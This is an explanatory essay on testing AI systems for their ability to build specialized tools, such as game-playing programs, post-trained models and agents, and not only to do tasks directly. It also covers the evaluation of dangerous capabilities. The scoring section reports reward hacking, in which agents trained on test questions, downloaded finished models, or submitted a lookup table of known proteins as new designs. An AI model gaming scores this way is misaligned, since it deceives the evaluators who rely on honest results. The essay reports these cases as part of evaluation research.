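# Measuring whether an AI system can build specialized tools, not only do tasks

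## Doing a task and building a system that does it

A general-purpose AI model, like those behind today's chatbots, can get a task done in two ways. It can do the task itself, producing each answer or action as needed (direct performance). It can also build a specialized system, meaning a program or trained model made for that task or a few like it, and have that system do the work. A model may be good at one and poor at the other, so people who test AI systems, whether for danger or for breadth of ability, have to decide which of the two they want to measure.

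In the video game Snake, the player steers a constantly moving snake toward apples and loses if it runs into a wall or its own body. A model can do this task itself by looking at pictures of the screen and choosing each turn while the game runs. It can also build a system that does the task, by writing a program beforehand that chooses every turn. *Think Offline, Act in Real Time* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared these approaches across 34 games, and one of its Snake runs shows what writing the program involves.

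The goal in that run was to eat six apples. The model, Qwen3.8-27B, wrote a program that found the snake's head by its pixels, estimated its speed and guessed where it would be a moment later. The first four versions ate 0, 0, 2 and 1 apples. The model then read a program that another copy of itself had written for the same task, and adopted its idea of treating the screen as a grid of squares. The fifth version worked out which squares the snake filled, searched outward from the head for a path to the apple, and ate all six. The program did all the steering during play, and the model itself was no better at steering than it had been at the start.

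### Models, agents and harnesses

A model of this kind is a program whose behavior depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights. Training sets these weights in stages, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes in order. In pre-training, developers feed the model huge amounts of text, images or audio. For the leading models, this takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of chips or more. The result is a "base model" with broad knowledge but little ability to apply it usefully. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant or a specialist, through further training on chosen examples (fine-tuning) or by rewarding good outputs and penalizing bad ones (reinforcement learning). Post-training takes far less computation, so an AI system with a single chip can attempt it on a small model in an afternoon and evening.

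On its own, a model only turns an input into an output. An agent is a model that works in steps. It reasons, runs code or calls a tool, reads the result and continues from there. The software around the model that makes this possible is the harness. *MedicalHarness* (2026) defines the harness as what controls what the model sees, how its actions take effect and when the session ends, and the agent as the model plus the harness. Claude Code and Codex, the coding products of Anthropic and OpenAI, are harnesses in this sense. Many papers call the harness a scaffold, but *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) notes that some authors use "scaffold" only for the parts put together before a run starts, a distinction that tends to blur once the run is going.

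*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a small base model and ten hours to post-train it. One agent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 running in Claude Code, had to make a base model better at writing short Python functions. It wrote a training script and started it on about 203,000 examples, but the run hit a time limit nearly six hours later, before it had finished. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, trained again, fixed a missing file that stopped the result from loading, and used the remaining time for one more round. The base model had solved none of the problems in the agent's first check, while the trained model solved 37%.

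Results like this depend on the harness as well as the model. When Rank and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max in OpenAI's own harness, the models it trained averaged about 20% across the tests. When they ran it in OpenCode, an open-source harness, the average was 7.7%, barely above the 7.5% that the base models scored before training. A score for building therefore measures the model and harness together, and a low score may only mean that the testers picked the wrong harness.

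### Six things a test might allow

Tests differ in how much a model may prepare and what it may use. The table shows six arrangements, each with Snake as the example.

| What the test allows | What this would mean in Snake | What acts when the task is done |
|---|---|---|
| Answering unaided | The model looks at the screen and names each turn | The model |
| Using an existing tool | The model asks a ready-made route finder for a path, then steers | The model, with the tool's help |
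| Modifying a tool | The model repairs a Snake program that misreads the board | The altered program, alone or with the model operating it |
| Writing a program | The model writes a Snake player from scratch | The program |
| Training a model | The model collects examples of play and trains a small network on them | The trained network |
| Building another agent | The model writes a harness in which some other model plays | The new agent, which decides its own steps |

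A rough way to tell doing a task from building a system that does it is to imagine switching the first model off once its preparations are over. If the task still gets done, the model has built something. The Snake program passes this check, but a model that does sums with a calculator fails, because the calculator does nothing until the model presses the keys.

Modifying an existing program can count as building a system or as part of doing a task. The repaired program may run by itself, or the model may use it as a slightly better tool. *Self-Harness* (2026) describes an unusual case in which the tool is the agent's own harness, the software around the model. The model reads records of its failures, proposes edits to the harness, and keeps the edits that pass a check. Its weights never change, so the agent that does the tasks afterwards has a modified harness but the same model.

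Code that a model writes in the middle of a task is harder to classify. Many tests that appear to measure direct performance let the model write and run a few lines of Python, and a model that answers one question with a throwaway script has, in a small way, made a tool. It still submits an answer rather than a tool, so it makes sense to count this as direct performance until the script handles new cases without the model. The boundary is fuzzy, so anyone reading a test result should check what the harness allowed the model to do.

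"Tool creation" also covers a wide range of difficulty. In LATM, an early system that the survey *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents* (2026) describes, one model writes a Python function and tests for it, and another model runs the function. The writer can be a powerful model and the user a weaker one, as *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) explains, so using a tool doesn't require the skill needed to make it. These early tools were very simple. *LLM Agents Making Agent Tools* (2025) says this was because the systems wrote every tool from scratch and couldn't run commands or read and write files.

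Current tests go much further. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) notes that language models have become good at operating existing scientific software, but that little is known about whether they can remake it. It gives agents a published description of a biological AI model, along with training data, and asks for a working equivalent. *Singularity-Bench* (Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) goes further still and asks agents to build other agents. In one task, an agent has six hours to write a coding harness using only Python's standard library, and a model that the testers supply then uses the harness to fix bugs. In another, the agent cannot change the harness and trains the model instead. In both tasks the new agent does the final work, but building it takes software design in the first and machine-learning engineering (preparing data, and training and testing models)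 in the second.

### How testers score a finished system

A test of direct performance scores the model's own output, while a test of building scores the output of the system the model built. Testing the built system requires some extra setup that ordinary tests don't need.

A building score depends partly on the compute budget, which is how much computing hardware the builder gets and for how long. The *PostTrainBench* agents had one high-end graphics chip for ten hours. Muthupandiyan and colleagues allowed twelve hours on a more modest chip, and Zhou and colleagues allowed between four and twelve hours on one to sixteen chips. Testers may also cap the number of attempts, as in the Snake run, where the limit was eight programs. With a cap of four, the best score on record would have been two apples, and a reader might well have concluded that the model couldn't write a Snake player. A failure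 at a small budget is therefore weak evidence that the builder would fail at a larger one.

Testers then score the finished system on held-out data, which the builder never sees and which they use only for scoring. Without this test, a system could do well by memorizing the answers. Muthupandiyan and colleagues keep the test data on a separate machine, which loads and tests the agent's tool at the end of the run.

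Raw scores on such tests are often hard to interpret, so testers set them beside a human reference, usually a system that human experts made for the same job. For *ReproBAIT* the reference is the published tool, and the result takes the form of a percentage:

fidelity = 100 × (score of the agent's tool) ÷ (score of the published tool)

A fidelity of 100% means only that the two tools perform equally well on that one measure, not that they are equally good in general. The same caution applies to *PostTrainBench*, where the reference is the developer's own post-trained version of each small model. The developers wanted a general-purpose assistant, whereas the agent only had to raise one score.

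Any target like this invites reward hacking, which means raising the score in a way the test's designers did not intend. Rank and colleagues caught some agents training on the test questions and others downloading a finished model instead of training their own. They used a second AI model to check for this, and gave flagged runs the score of the untrained base model.

A held-out test doesn't always help. One *ReproBAIT* task required a tool that generates new protein structures, and the score depended on whether a protein could plausibly fold into each structure. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol submitted a lookup table of known structures. Its average fidelity was about 100%, but between 86% and 98% of the proteins it produced were near copies of entries in a public database. Because the task was to invent proteins, there was no answer key to hide, and real proteins score very well on a test of whether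 a protein could be real. The investigators had to examine the tool's output to discover that it didn't do what they had asked.

### What the tests are for

The difference between doing a task and building a system that does it matters in two kinds of evaluation. One is the dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a model could materially help someone cause severe harm, such as a biological attack or a large cyberattack. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the aim as judging whether a system is near or past the level of ability that makes such harm possible. Evaluators can't let the harm happen, so they use proxy tasks, which can be far from the real one. In the paper's example, they test whether a model helps an amateur pass a multiple-choice exam on making a pathogen, since they can't watch the amateur build a bioweapon with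 its help.

AI companies rely on these results when deciding whether and how to release a model, and they increasingly bring in outsiders to help with testing. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) reports that these outsiders often get limited access, information and time. These limits probably affect tests of building more than question sets, because a single attempt at building can take half a day.

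Evaluations of generality measure how wide a range of tasks a model can handle. Systems can range from narrow AI, such as a chess program, to artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system that would match or beat people at all or nearly all cognitive tasks. Today's models are somewhere in between, doing very hard things well and some simple things badly. Evaluators want to know how close these models are to general intelligence and which abilities they still lack.

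In either case, the score has to represent something outside the test, and how well it does so is called its construct validity. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) divide a benchmark (a standardized test for AI systems) into a phenomenon, a task that represents it, a metric that scores the task, and a claim based on the score. In the GSM8K benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the answer matches exactly. Any link between these parts can fail. For example, questions from an exam that bans calculators use small numbers, so a high score on them would not predict how well a model handles large ones. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that only 53% of the papers offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

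Some tests measure something other than what they claim to. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared how 56 benchmarks rank models and found that one measure of social bias ranks them more like the reasoning tests than like the other bias tests. A different problem matters more for the distinction between doing and building. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) calls it a failure of content validity, in which a test covers only an easily measured part of what it claims to cover. Watching a model play Snake is a fair test of whether it chooses good moves, but it can't show that nobody could get a good Snake player out of the model, because it doesn't test whether the model can build one, which is the approach that worked.

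### The question in its two forms

An AI system can sometimes get better results by building a system to do a task than by doing the task itself. In *Build, Don't Play* (Ma and Wang, 2026), AI agents built a system to play Hearthstone Battlegrounds, an eight-player strategy game with nearly a thousand interacting cards, while a human set the goals and settled unclear rules. The finished system answered 91% of the paper's test tasks correctly, compared with 63% for the best language model playing directly.

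Evaluators could respond to gaps of this kind by replacing tests of direct performance with tests of building, or by keeping the direct tests and adding building tests. Replacement needs more evidence. It is safe only if the building score captures everything useful in the direct score, so a model that builds badly must never turn out to be capable or dangerous when it acts for itself. Adding building tests is justified if they reveal something that direct tests miss in enough cases, and if that information is worth the cost of the computing and the evaluators' time.

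The answer may also differ between evaluations of danger and evaluations of generality. Someone judging danger wants to know whether a harm is achievable by any route, so they can conclude little from a low score on one route if the other is untested. Generality is harder to judge because part of the dispute is about definitions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines a capability as what a system can do, and how competently, "in specific conditions." Suppose a model loses at Snake but can write a program that wins. Whether it has the capability to play Snake depends on whether the conditions include an hour with a code editor, and no experiment can decide that.

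## The arguments for and against testing the ability to build

The basic argument for testing the ability to build is that anyone who can use a capable model can also use whatever it makes. A test in which the model does tasks itself measures only part of what a user could get from it, so the score is a lower bound on the total.

A language model's skill at choosing chess moves can greatly understate the quality of chess it can provide. *LLM Chess* (2025) ranked more than 50 models by having them choose moves against an opponent that played at random, and measured, among other things, how often their moves were legal. But Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues point out in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) that with modern computers it is "not particularly difficult" to write a program that plays far better than Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the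 greatest human player ever. A model that can write such a program can give its user superhuman chess even if its own play ranks low.

The argument is stronger when the task is dangerous. A developer can train a model to refuse harmful requests and close the accounts of users who keep making them, but neither step affects a program the model has already delivered. The program's owner can give copies to people who never had access to the model, and the program may work faster and cost less to run than the model would. A test that only measured how well the model does the task itself might show that it is slow and clumsy, and would miss the risk from programs it can build.

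An early version of the idea appears in Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which predates today's agents. It described advanced AI as a collection of services rather than a single mind, and gave special importance to "the service of developing new services." On this view, general intelligence is the ability to develop new capabilities, and skill at any one task is a product of that ability.

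These arguments don't show that direct tests mislead in practice. If models that do a task badly also build bad tools for it, evaluators could use the direct score to estimate both abilities. Only experiments that test the same model on both can show whether the two abilities are linked in this way.

### Chollet's account of skill and intelligence

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, distinguished more exactly between having a skill and being able to produce one. He objected to the habit of judging AI by its results at games. When a person plays chess well, we can infer intelligence because they must have used some general ability to learn the game. We can't infer the same of a machine, since its engineers may have put the skill there. In one of Chollet's examples, an engineer studies a type of IQ question and writes a program that answers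 it. The program scores well, but only because of the engineer's intelligence.

Chollet therefore defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks. In the formal version, the intelligent system generates a "skill program" that responds to the task in its place. During training, the task presents a situation, the current skill program responds, and a scoring function returns a score and feedback. The system uses the feedback to update itself, then generates another program. When training ends, it produces a final program, which responds to new situations without the system's help. Skill is that program's average score over all possible evaluations.

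The Snake run described earlier fits this scheme closely, with the language model as the intelligent system and its successive Snake players as the skill programs. But Chollet calls the separation between system and program a "conceptual device," a way of describing what a learner can do at a given moment. A person who has learned Snake has a skill program in this sense but hasn't written any code. Chollet's account supports measuring how well a system acquires skills, and writing software is only one way to acquire them.

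It also requires a control that most building tests lack. Chollet argues that developers can "buy" skill at any task by supplying enough prior knowledge or training data, so a fair measure has to discount both. For prior knowledge, let S be the shortest program that solves the task well enough, and M the system before training. H(S) is the length of the shortest description of S, and H(S | M) is the length of the shortest description for someone who already has M. Then:

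priors = [H(S) − H(S | M)] ÷ H(S)

Suppose a good Snake player takes 1,000 bits to describe from scratch but only 100 bits given everything in the model. The priors are then 0.9, meaning that the model started with nine-tenths of the solution. The "generalization difficulty" of a task is a similar ratio, H(S | T) ÷ H(S), where T is the simplest program that would have been perfect in training. This is the share of the solution that training alone doesn't supply, so it is zero if T also passes the final test. A system shows more intelligence if it reaches the same skill on a more difficult task with less prior knowledge and less practice. Nobody can compute these lengths exactly, so in practice the formulas are a guide to designing tests.

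A modern language model has probably read many Snake programs, so by this standard, building a working Snake player is weak evidence of its intelligence. This doesn't matter for judging danger, because a harmful program pieced together from remembered examples does the same damage as an original one. Evaluators of danger should therefore give the model every advantage, while evaluators of generality need tasks that are new to the model and its developers. It would be hard to design one building test for both purposes.

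*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts efficient learning, Chollet's definition of intelligence, as one sign of intelligence but doubts that it covers everything people mean by the word. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that a high score on ARC, Chollet's benchmark of abstract grid puzzles, may show an aptitude for such puzzles rather than general intelligence. The same paper still defends the approach because high scores on familiar tasks can hide an inability to handle unfamiliar ones. A building benchmark could easily have the same weakness as ARC. If every task asks for a small model trained in Python on a tidy dataset, the score may not predict performance on other kinds of building.

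### Measuring adaptability instead of generality

In February 2026, Goldfeder and colleagues, including the neural-network pioneer Yann LeCun, proposed that researchers stop aiming for general intelligence. They sort existing definitions of it by which tasks count and by whether a system must be able to do those tasks straight away or be able to learn them. They object that definitions based on doing tasks give evaluators an endless list of tasks to test. Definitions based on learning have an obvious measure, which is how quickly the system learns something new.

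Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing artificial general intelligence (AGI) with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence," meaning a system that could adapt to beat humans at any task they can do and to perform useful tasks they can't. This is close to Chollet's view, but they don't call human-like intelligence general and see no need to benchmark progress against humans. They favor specialized systems because resources are limited. A system that devotes all its capacity to one task can usually beat one that spreads the same capacity over many, so they don't expect the best AI for folding proteins to be the best at folding laundry.

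That is a reason to want specialized systems, but it isn't evidence that a general model can make them, and the paper reports no experiment and offers no test. Measuring speed would also require decisions that Goldfeder and colleagues haven't made. They don't define the "utility" that makes a task worth learning. They want to measure speed under realistic limits on resources but don't set the limits. A builder with ten times the hardware may well finish sooner without being more adaptable. Evaluators would still have to choose which new tasks to time, which brings back part of the endless list. It's also unclear whether a model that writes a separate chess program has itself adapted to chess, which is the main question to settle for a building test.

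### How definitions of general intelligence treat tools

Researchers who define general intelligence have written more about using tools than about making them, and they disagree even about use. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), which introduced Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI," defines AGI by what a system can accomplish, not by how it does so. By that definition, writing a program to play Snake is as good a way to win as any other. The paper also calls the ability to learn new skills essential to generality, since nobody can prepare a system for every use in advance.

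"Levels of AGI" leaves open whether the people an AI is compared with should be allowed tools "as an aid to human performance." To judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough, for example, it suggests a comparison with a driver who has modern safety aids. The paper rates the chess program Stockfish and the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold as superhuman but narrow. Its scheme has no obvious place for a general model that plays chess poorly but could write a program like Stockfish.

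In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a later Google DeepMind framework, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) take a firmer position and recommend testing the whole system, including any built-in tools, because outsiders often can't see or separate its parts. They admit that a model's measured intelligence then depends on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. A test of historical knowledge also becomes a test of search if the system can look up the answers. At the very least, they say, human participants should get the same tools as the AI. For a building test, that would mean giving people a code editor and several hours to use it.

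Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, are much less willing to give credit for tools. They define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult, and they score ten abilities, worth 10% each, with tasks adapted from psychological tests. GPT-5, a leading model in 2025, scored 57%. They want to measure the abilities themselves and warn against "capability contortions," in which a system uses one strength to cover for a weakness. One of their examples is a model that searches the internet because its own recall is unreliable. Speed is one of the ten abilities. GPT-5 got 3 of the 10 points for speed, with none for reaction time. Writing a fast Snake program would presumably not raise that score, because the model itself would be no faster.

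The boundary between a system's mind and its tools isn't completely clear. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that long-term memory might take the form of an added module that keeps adjusting the model's weights. A trained add-on can therefore count as part of the system's mind, unlike a search engine.

The same paper treats danger differently. It defines "Pandemic AI" as an AI that can engineer and produce new pathogens that could cause a pandemic, and "Cyberwarfare AI" by the attacks it can design and execute. These definitions don't restrict how the AI does this, so it could meet them by building and using a specialized system. The paper also defines "Recursive AI," which could carry out all of AI research and development without human input, and says such systems could arrive before or after AGI. Someone could therefore leave the ability to build out of a score for general intelligence and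 still require it in an assessment of danger.

By contrast, *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) treats AGI as a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist. Scientists routinely make their own instruments and models, so a system that couldn't build such tools would probably fall short of this standard.

### Existing tools, missing data and borrowed skill

People who want a superhuman chess program don't need a language model to write one, because they can download Stockfish for free. Where a good specialized tool already exists, the ability to build another adds little, and evaluators would learn more by testing whether the model can find and operate the existing one. This is a good reason to leave some tasks out of a building test, but it doesn't apply when nobody has made the tool, when its owner keeps it private, or when it needs changes for a new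 purpose. It also matters less when the test is meant to measure generality, because a working chess program can be evidence about the model that built it even if nobody needs another one.

*The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) examined whether general models make specialized systems unnecessary. Across nine kinds of data, it found that language-based systems can match the predictive performance of specialized models. It argues that this doesn't make them replacements, because equally accurate systems can differ in their internal structure and the amount of computation they need. When language alone wasn't enough, successful systems tended to bring back specialized parts, including external tools. If that pattern holds, some specialized systems will still be worth building.

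A shortage of data may be a bigger obstacle than a lack of skill. A model that can write any training script still can't supply laboratory measurements that nobody has made, which is a particular concern in biology. Chollet observes that even a simple lookup table can solve any task that offers unlimited training data, "such as any video game," so success in games may overstate what a model could build elsewhere. Evaluators can test whether data is the obstacle by varying the data they provide. If a model builds well only with good data, the shortage won't stop someone who already has that data.

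Another objection is that a program's skill at a task doesn't show that its author understands the task. This is true, and people who write chess programs usually lose to them. Evaluators should therefore report a good score for the product only as a score for building. In assessments of danger, the builder's understanding matters mainly because a builder that can't judge its own product may not notice that the product is broken.

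### Whether outcome tests already include building

The most general objection is that separate tests of building ability are redundant. In some tests, including many of hacking ability, evaluators give an agent a goal and a computer and score only the outcome. An agent that would do better by writing a program can write one, and its score will reflect the result. On this view, evaluators only need to lift any ban on writing code.

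Letting a model run code can make a large difference. *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2026) compared three ways for a model to solve algorithmic problems: reasoning in words, working through code without running it, and running the code. The coding model qwen3-coder got about 30% right in words, 27% by working through code and 56% by running it. The gain came from running code rather than writing it, though the comparison is rough because the number of scored answers varied between the three conditions. In a different setup, where the models worked recursively, code and words scored within about two percentage points of each other, with words slightly better for Claude Haiku 4.5 and code slightly better for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

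These results concern writing code to help solve a problem, which is still doing the task directly. Building a system for later use takes longer, and an outcome test may not allow enough time. An agent can't spend ten hours training a small model during a one-hour task. Even with enough time, building may be a poor choice for the test but an excellent one for the real use it represents, because whether building is worthwhile depends largely on how often the task repeats.

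### When building pays for itself

Suppose that building a system costs B once, each use of it costs r, and each direct attempt by the model costs d. For n uses, working directly costs n × d, while building costs B + n × r. The two are equal when n × (d − r) = B, so building starts to pay after this many uses:

n = B ÷ (d − r)

If r is as large as d, building never saves money. The formula also assumes that the builder always succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the builder needs 1/p attempts on average, and the expected break-even point becomes B ÷ [p × (d − r)]. All the figures in this table are invented.

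| Case | B | r | d | Chance that a build succeeds | Uses needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $500 | $0.001 | $0.50 | Certain | About 1,002 |
| Unreliable builder | $500 | $0.001 | $0.50 | One in four | About 4,008 |
| Model and computing prices fall by 90% | $50 | $0.001 | $0.05 | Certain | About 1,020 |
| Expensive direct work | $500 | $0.001 | $20 | Certain | About 25 |

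The price cut barely changes the break-even point because it makes both building and direct work cheaper. But it lets more people afford to build, since the initial outlay falls from $500 to $50.

In the starting case, an agent facing a 300-question test should answer the questions itself for $150 rather than spend just over $500 on a system. A user with 100,000 similar questions would pay $50,000 for direct answers and $600 for the system. The outcome test would correctly measure what a cost-conscious agent does with 300 questions, but not what it could achieve with 100,000. The claim that outcome tests already include building is therefore weakest when the real use is much larger than the test. Evaluators could fix this by telling the agent to prepare for 100,000 questions and scoring the system it builds, but they would then be testing the ability to build.

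In assessments of danger, n should include uses by everyone who might use the tool. A tool that one person uses ten times isn't worth $500 in the starting case, but it is if 200 people each use it ten times.

The unreliable builder breaks even at 4,008 uses only if it can recognize its failures. If it can't, there is a three-in-four chance that the first program it builds is broken, and its user may rely on it anyway. Building therefore suits tasks where results can be scored quickly and with few resources. It takes minutes to find out whether a Snake program works, but it could take years for a program that chooses long-term investments.

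The need for fast reactions favors building even more strongly than repetition does. The formula assumes that both methods work, but the direct method is sometimes too slow to work at all. Burnell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which has to identify hazards quickly as well as correctly. If a model takes ten seconds to interpret each camera image, paying for more of its answers won't help, so a fast specialized system is worth building even for a single trip.

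Building is less useful when the goal is unclear or keeps changing, because someone has to decide in advance what the system should do. Chollet argues that a task score is the right measure only if it captures exactly what people want from the system. OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2, beat top human players after 45,000 years of practice. Once the public could play against it, people who weren't champions found reliable ways to win within days. A builder in that position has to pay for repairs or start again. If the task changed every 500 uses, and each change required a new system, the builder in the starting case would save about $250 between changes and never recover its $500. Scarce data can also make B too large for any realistic number of uses to justify.

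Some dangerous tasks also offer little that a model could use to build a specialized tool. A scammer's conversation with a particular victim, for example, happens only once, follows no fixed script and gives no ongoing measure of success. A model might be very good at such conversations but unable to build a tool that could conduct them. Evaluators who had replaced their direct tests with building tests could not detect that skill.

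## Experiments comparing a model's own play with the programs it writes

Games allow a direct comparison between a model's own play and the programs it writes, because both are scored the same way. The study by Qiu and colleagues that produced the Snake run is the largest such comparison. It used GameWorld, a set of 34 video games with five tasks each. The player sees only the screen, and the game keeps running while the player thinks. The score is progress toward the task's goal, so eating three of six apples counts as 50%.

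### Playing directly, with a queue of moves

A model that takes several seconds to answer can't react to every frame of a video game, so Qiu and colleagues had the model queue its moves in advance. Every 0.2 seconds, the harness carries out the next move in the queue. Meanwhile, the model looks at recent screenshots and the moves still waiting, and adds another batch to the end. In the basic setting, a batch contains 15 moves, or three seconds of play.

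The queue keeps the player moving but forces it to act on old information. Suppose the model needs L seconds to write a batch of moves. The moves already in the queue must last at least L seconds, or the player will stand idle. The new batch must also last at least L seconds, while the model writes the next one. The model therefore has to plan at least 2L seconds ahead. Qwen3.8-27B typically took about four seconds per batch, so it had to plan about eight seconds ahead. When each batch held only three seconds of moves, its queue was empty more than half the time.

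The direct player in the main comparison, RTC-2B, was much smaller and somewhat faster. Qiu and colleagues started from a model with about two billion weights, trained it to imitate Qwen3.8-27B on 395 other browser games, and then used reinforcement learning to improve its scores. On 31 of the GameWorld tasks, this training raised its average progress from 5.08% to 21.82%, almost exactly what Qwen3.8-27B achieved with the same three-second batches.

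### Writing a program between attempts

In the other half of the study, Qwen3.8-27B wrote programs in Claude Code. It received the task's instructions and a recording of RTC-2B playing for up to a minute. It could study the images and test code on them until it used up its allowance of about 262,000 tokens (the word fragments that models write in). To see anything new, it had to submit a program, which played unchanged for up to 60 seconds. It could then review the screenshots, timings and error messages and revise its code. It had eight submissions, and it never saw the official score, only what the game showed on screen.

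One of the resulting programs, which is 153 lines long, plays 2048, a puzzle in which the player slides numbered tiles together. It identifies the tile in each of the 16 squares by the color near one corner, then works out the result of moving up or left. If both moves are possible, it picks the one that merges more tiles. Each decision takes about 5 milliseconds. The program passed its target of 1,024 points after 26 seconds and had 3,192 when the minute ended.

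Across all 170 tasks, the programs averaged 47.80% progress and RTC-2B averaged 30.90%. The programs reached the goal in 27.79% of runs, compared with 12.65% for RTC-2B. Their lead was largest in puzzles, at 70.81% to 35.74%, and smallest in platform games, at 28.76% to 22.76%. Direct play was better in five games, including Tetris, where RTC-2B led by 19 points. If a task counts as solved when any of four runs reached the goal, only the programs solved 41 tasks, only RTC-2B solved five, and both solved 35.

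A 27-billion-parameter model wrote the programs, and a different, far smaller model played. These figures therefore show that programs can beat a trained player, but not whether the same model does better by writing programs or by playing.

### The same model playing and programming

Qiu and colleagues also tested Qwen3.8-27B at both direct play and programming, on one demanding task from each of 31 games. For direct play, they tried both the queue and GameWorld's standard controls. For programming, the model started with either RTC-2B's recording or only the first screenshot. They ran each arrangement four times per task.

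| What Qwen3.8-27B did | Average progress | Progress in the best of four runs | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Played with the standard controls | 24.99% | 32.18% | 7.26% |
| Played with three-second batches | 21.83% | 32.51% | 5.65% |
| Played with six-second batches | 26.46% | 36.89% | 11.29% |
| Wrote programs, starting from one screenshot | 32.26% | 48.00% | 11.29% |
| Wrote programs, starting from a recording | 32.30% | 50.34% | 14.52% |

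When the same model both plays directly and writes the programs, the programs' lead falls from about 17 points to about six, and even that lead is uncertain. For programs that started from a recording, the 95% interval for the difference runs from −1.60 to 13.15 points, so the true difference could be zero. For programs that started from one screenshot, the interval only just excludes zero, and those programs reached the goal no more often than the best direct-play setting.

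The two kinds of run also allowed different numbers of attempts. A direct run was one 180-second session, while a programming run had up to eight 60-second sessions and was scored on the best one. Taking the best of several attempts raises a score even if the player learns nothing between them.

The best-of-four column gives a rough idea of how much this matters. When Qwen3.8-27B played four times with six-second batches and only its best run counted, it averaged 36.89%, more than the 32.30% for a single programming run. That comparison favors direct play, because four sessions add up to 720 seconds and a programming run had at most 480. With equal playing time, the advantage of programming on these hard tasks might be small or nonexistent. Programming's lead over RTC-2B on all 170 tasks is better supported, because RTC-2B's best of four runs averaged 44.57%, below the average for a single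 programming run.

However, some of the benefit from extra attempts is a real benefit of building. In the game Edge Surf, where the target was 800 points, the recording of RTC-2B reached 485. Qwen3.8-27B's first program reached 751, and its revision reached 893. The direct player had no comparable chance to study one session and prepare for the next. A fairer test would let it keep notes between eight sessions, then try both players in new games. Qiu and colleagues didn't rerun the winning programs, so their scores show each run's best result, not how reliably a program could repeat it.

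### Retraining the player for one game

An AI system can also build a specialized player by retraining a model instead of writing code. Qiu and colleagues also had GPT-6 Astra, a much stronger OpenAI model, lead an attempt to retrain RTC-2B for a single game, Stack. In Stack, a block slides back and forth, and the player has to drop it squarely onto a tower. The game cuts off any part that hangs over the edge, so small errors add up. The goal was 30 layers, and if every drop keeps 95% of the block, only about a fifth of it is left by then.

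Astra wrote its own simulator of Stack, had Qwen3.8-27B produce examples of good play, and trained RTC-2B on them. It then used reinforcement learning, with a reward that compared eight possible replies with one another, so a bad drop could earn a reward if the others were worse. An audit found 115 drops that lost more than half of the block and still counted as good. Astra switched to a stricter reward, but the average tower in the real game grew only from 1.75 layers to 3.25.

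The task was possible, since a hand-written program that knew the simulator's colors and geometry finished the tower in 14 of 16 simulator games, using the same screenshots and three-second delay. The programs that Qwen3.8-27B wrote for the real game reached about five layers on average and eleven at best. But the small model from which Qiu and colleagues had made RTC-2B also reached about five layers, without any retraining, when it played through GameWorld's standard controls. The choice of harness therefore mattered at least as much as the retraining. The results are weak evidence about training in general because they cover only one game, with four attempts per player.

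Written programs compared better with trained networks in an earlier experiment on three Atari games. In *Learning Game-Playing Agents with Generative Code Optimization*, Kuang, Rong and colleagues (2025) had a language model repeatedly revise Python programs. The Pong program won by the maximum 21 points after 43 minutes of development. Networks trained by two standard methods scored 20 after about ten hours and 19 after about two and a half. In Breakout and Space Invaders, the programs scored between the two networks. But the software gave the programs the exact position and speed of every object, and people supplied starter code and hints about strategy. The experiment compares two kinds of specialized system and doesn't test how well the language model itself would have played.

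### Programs for text games

Text games remove the time pressure and the need to interpret a screen, both of which handicap a model that plays directly. *AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2026) used them to test Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's smaller models. The model wrote a program to play the game, then revised it after seeing the errors the program made. The software kept many versions and chose which to revise next, sometimes the best so far and sometimes a less explored one. A version scored zero if it made an illegal move and 0.5 + 0.5r otherwise, where r is the game's reward, from 0 to 1. The model could make up to 256 revisions and made 89 on average.

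Lou and colleagues tested Flash in three arrangements on 16 one-player games. When Flash chose the moves itself, its average reward was 0.673. When it chose the moves but a program it had written rejected illegal ones, the average was 0.745. When a program it had written played alone, the average was 0.870. The program did better than Flash's own play in nine games and equally well in the other seven. These results are much clearer evidence than the GameWorld comparison that a model can write programs that play better than it does. However, the programs were developed over dozens of practice rounds, while Flash had no practice for its own play.

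The programs' average score was also slightly higher than the 0.844 scored by GPT-5.2-High, a larger OpenAI model set to reason at length, but the game-by-game results are less impressive.

| Game | Flash playing | Flash's program | GPT-5.2-High playing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2048 | 0.215 | 0.912 | 0.745 |
| Fifteen Puzzle | 0.107 | 0.597 | 0.183 |
| Peg Jump | 0.325 | 1.000 | 0.429 |
| Bandit | 0.398 | 0.459 | 1.000 |
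| Blackjack | 0.410 | 0.410 | 0.480 |
| Minesweeper | 0.637 | 0.940 | 1.000 |
| Secretary | 0.550 | 0.750 | 0.800 |
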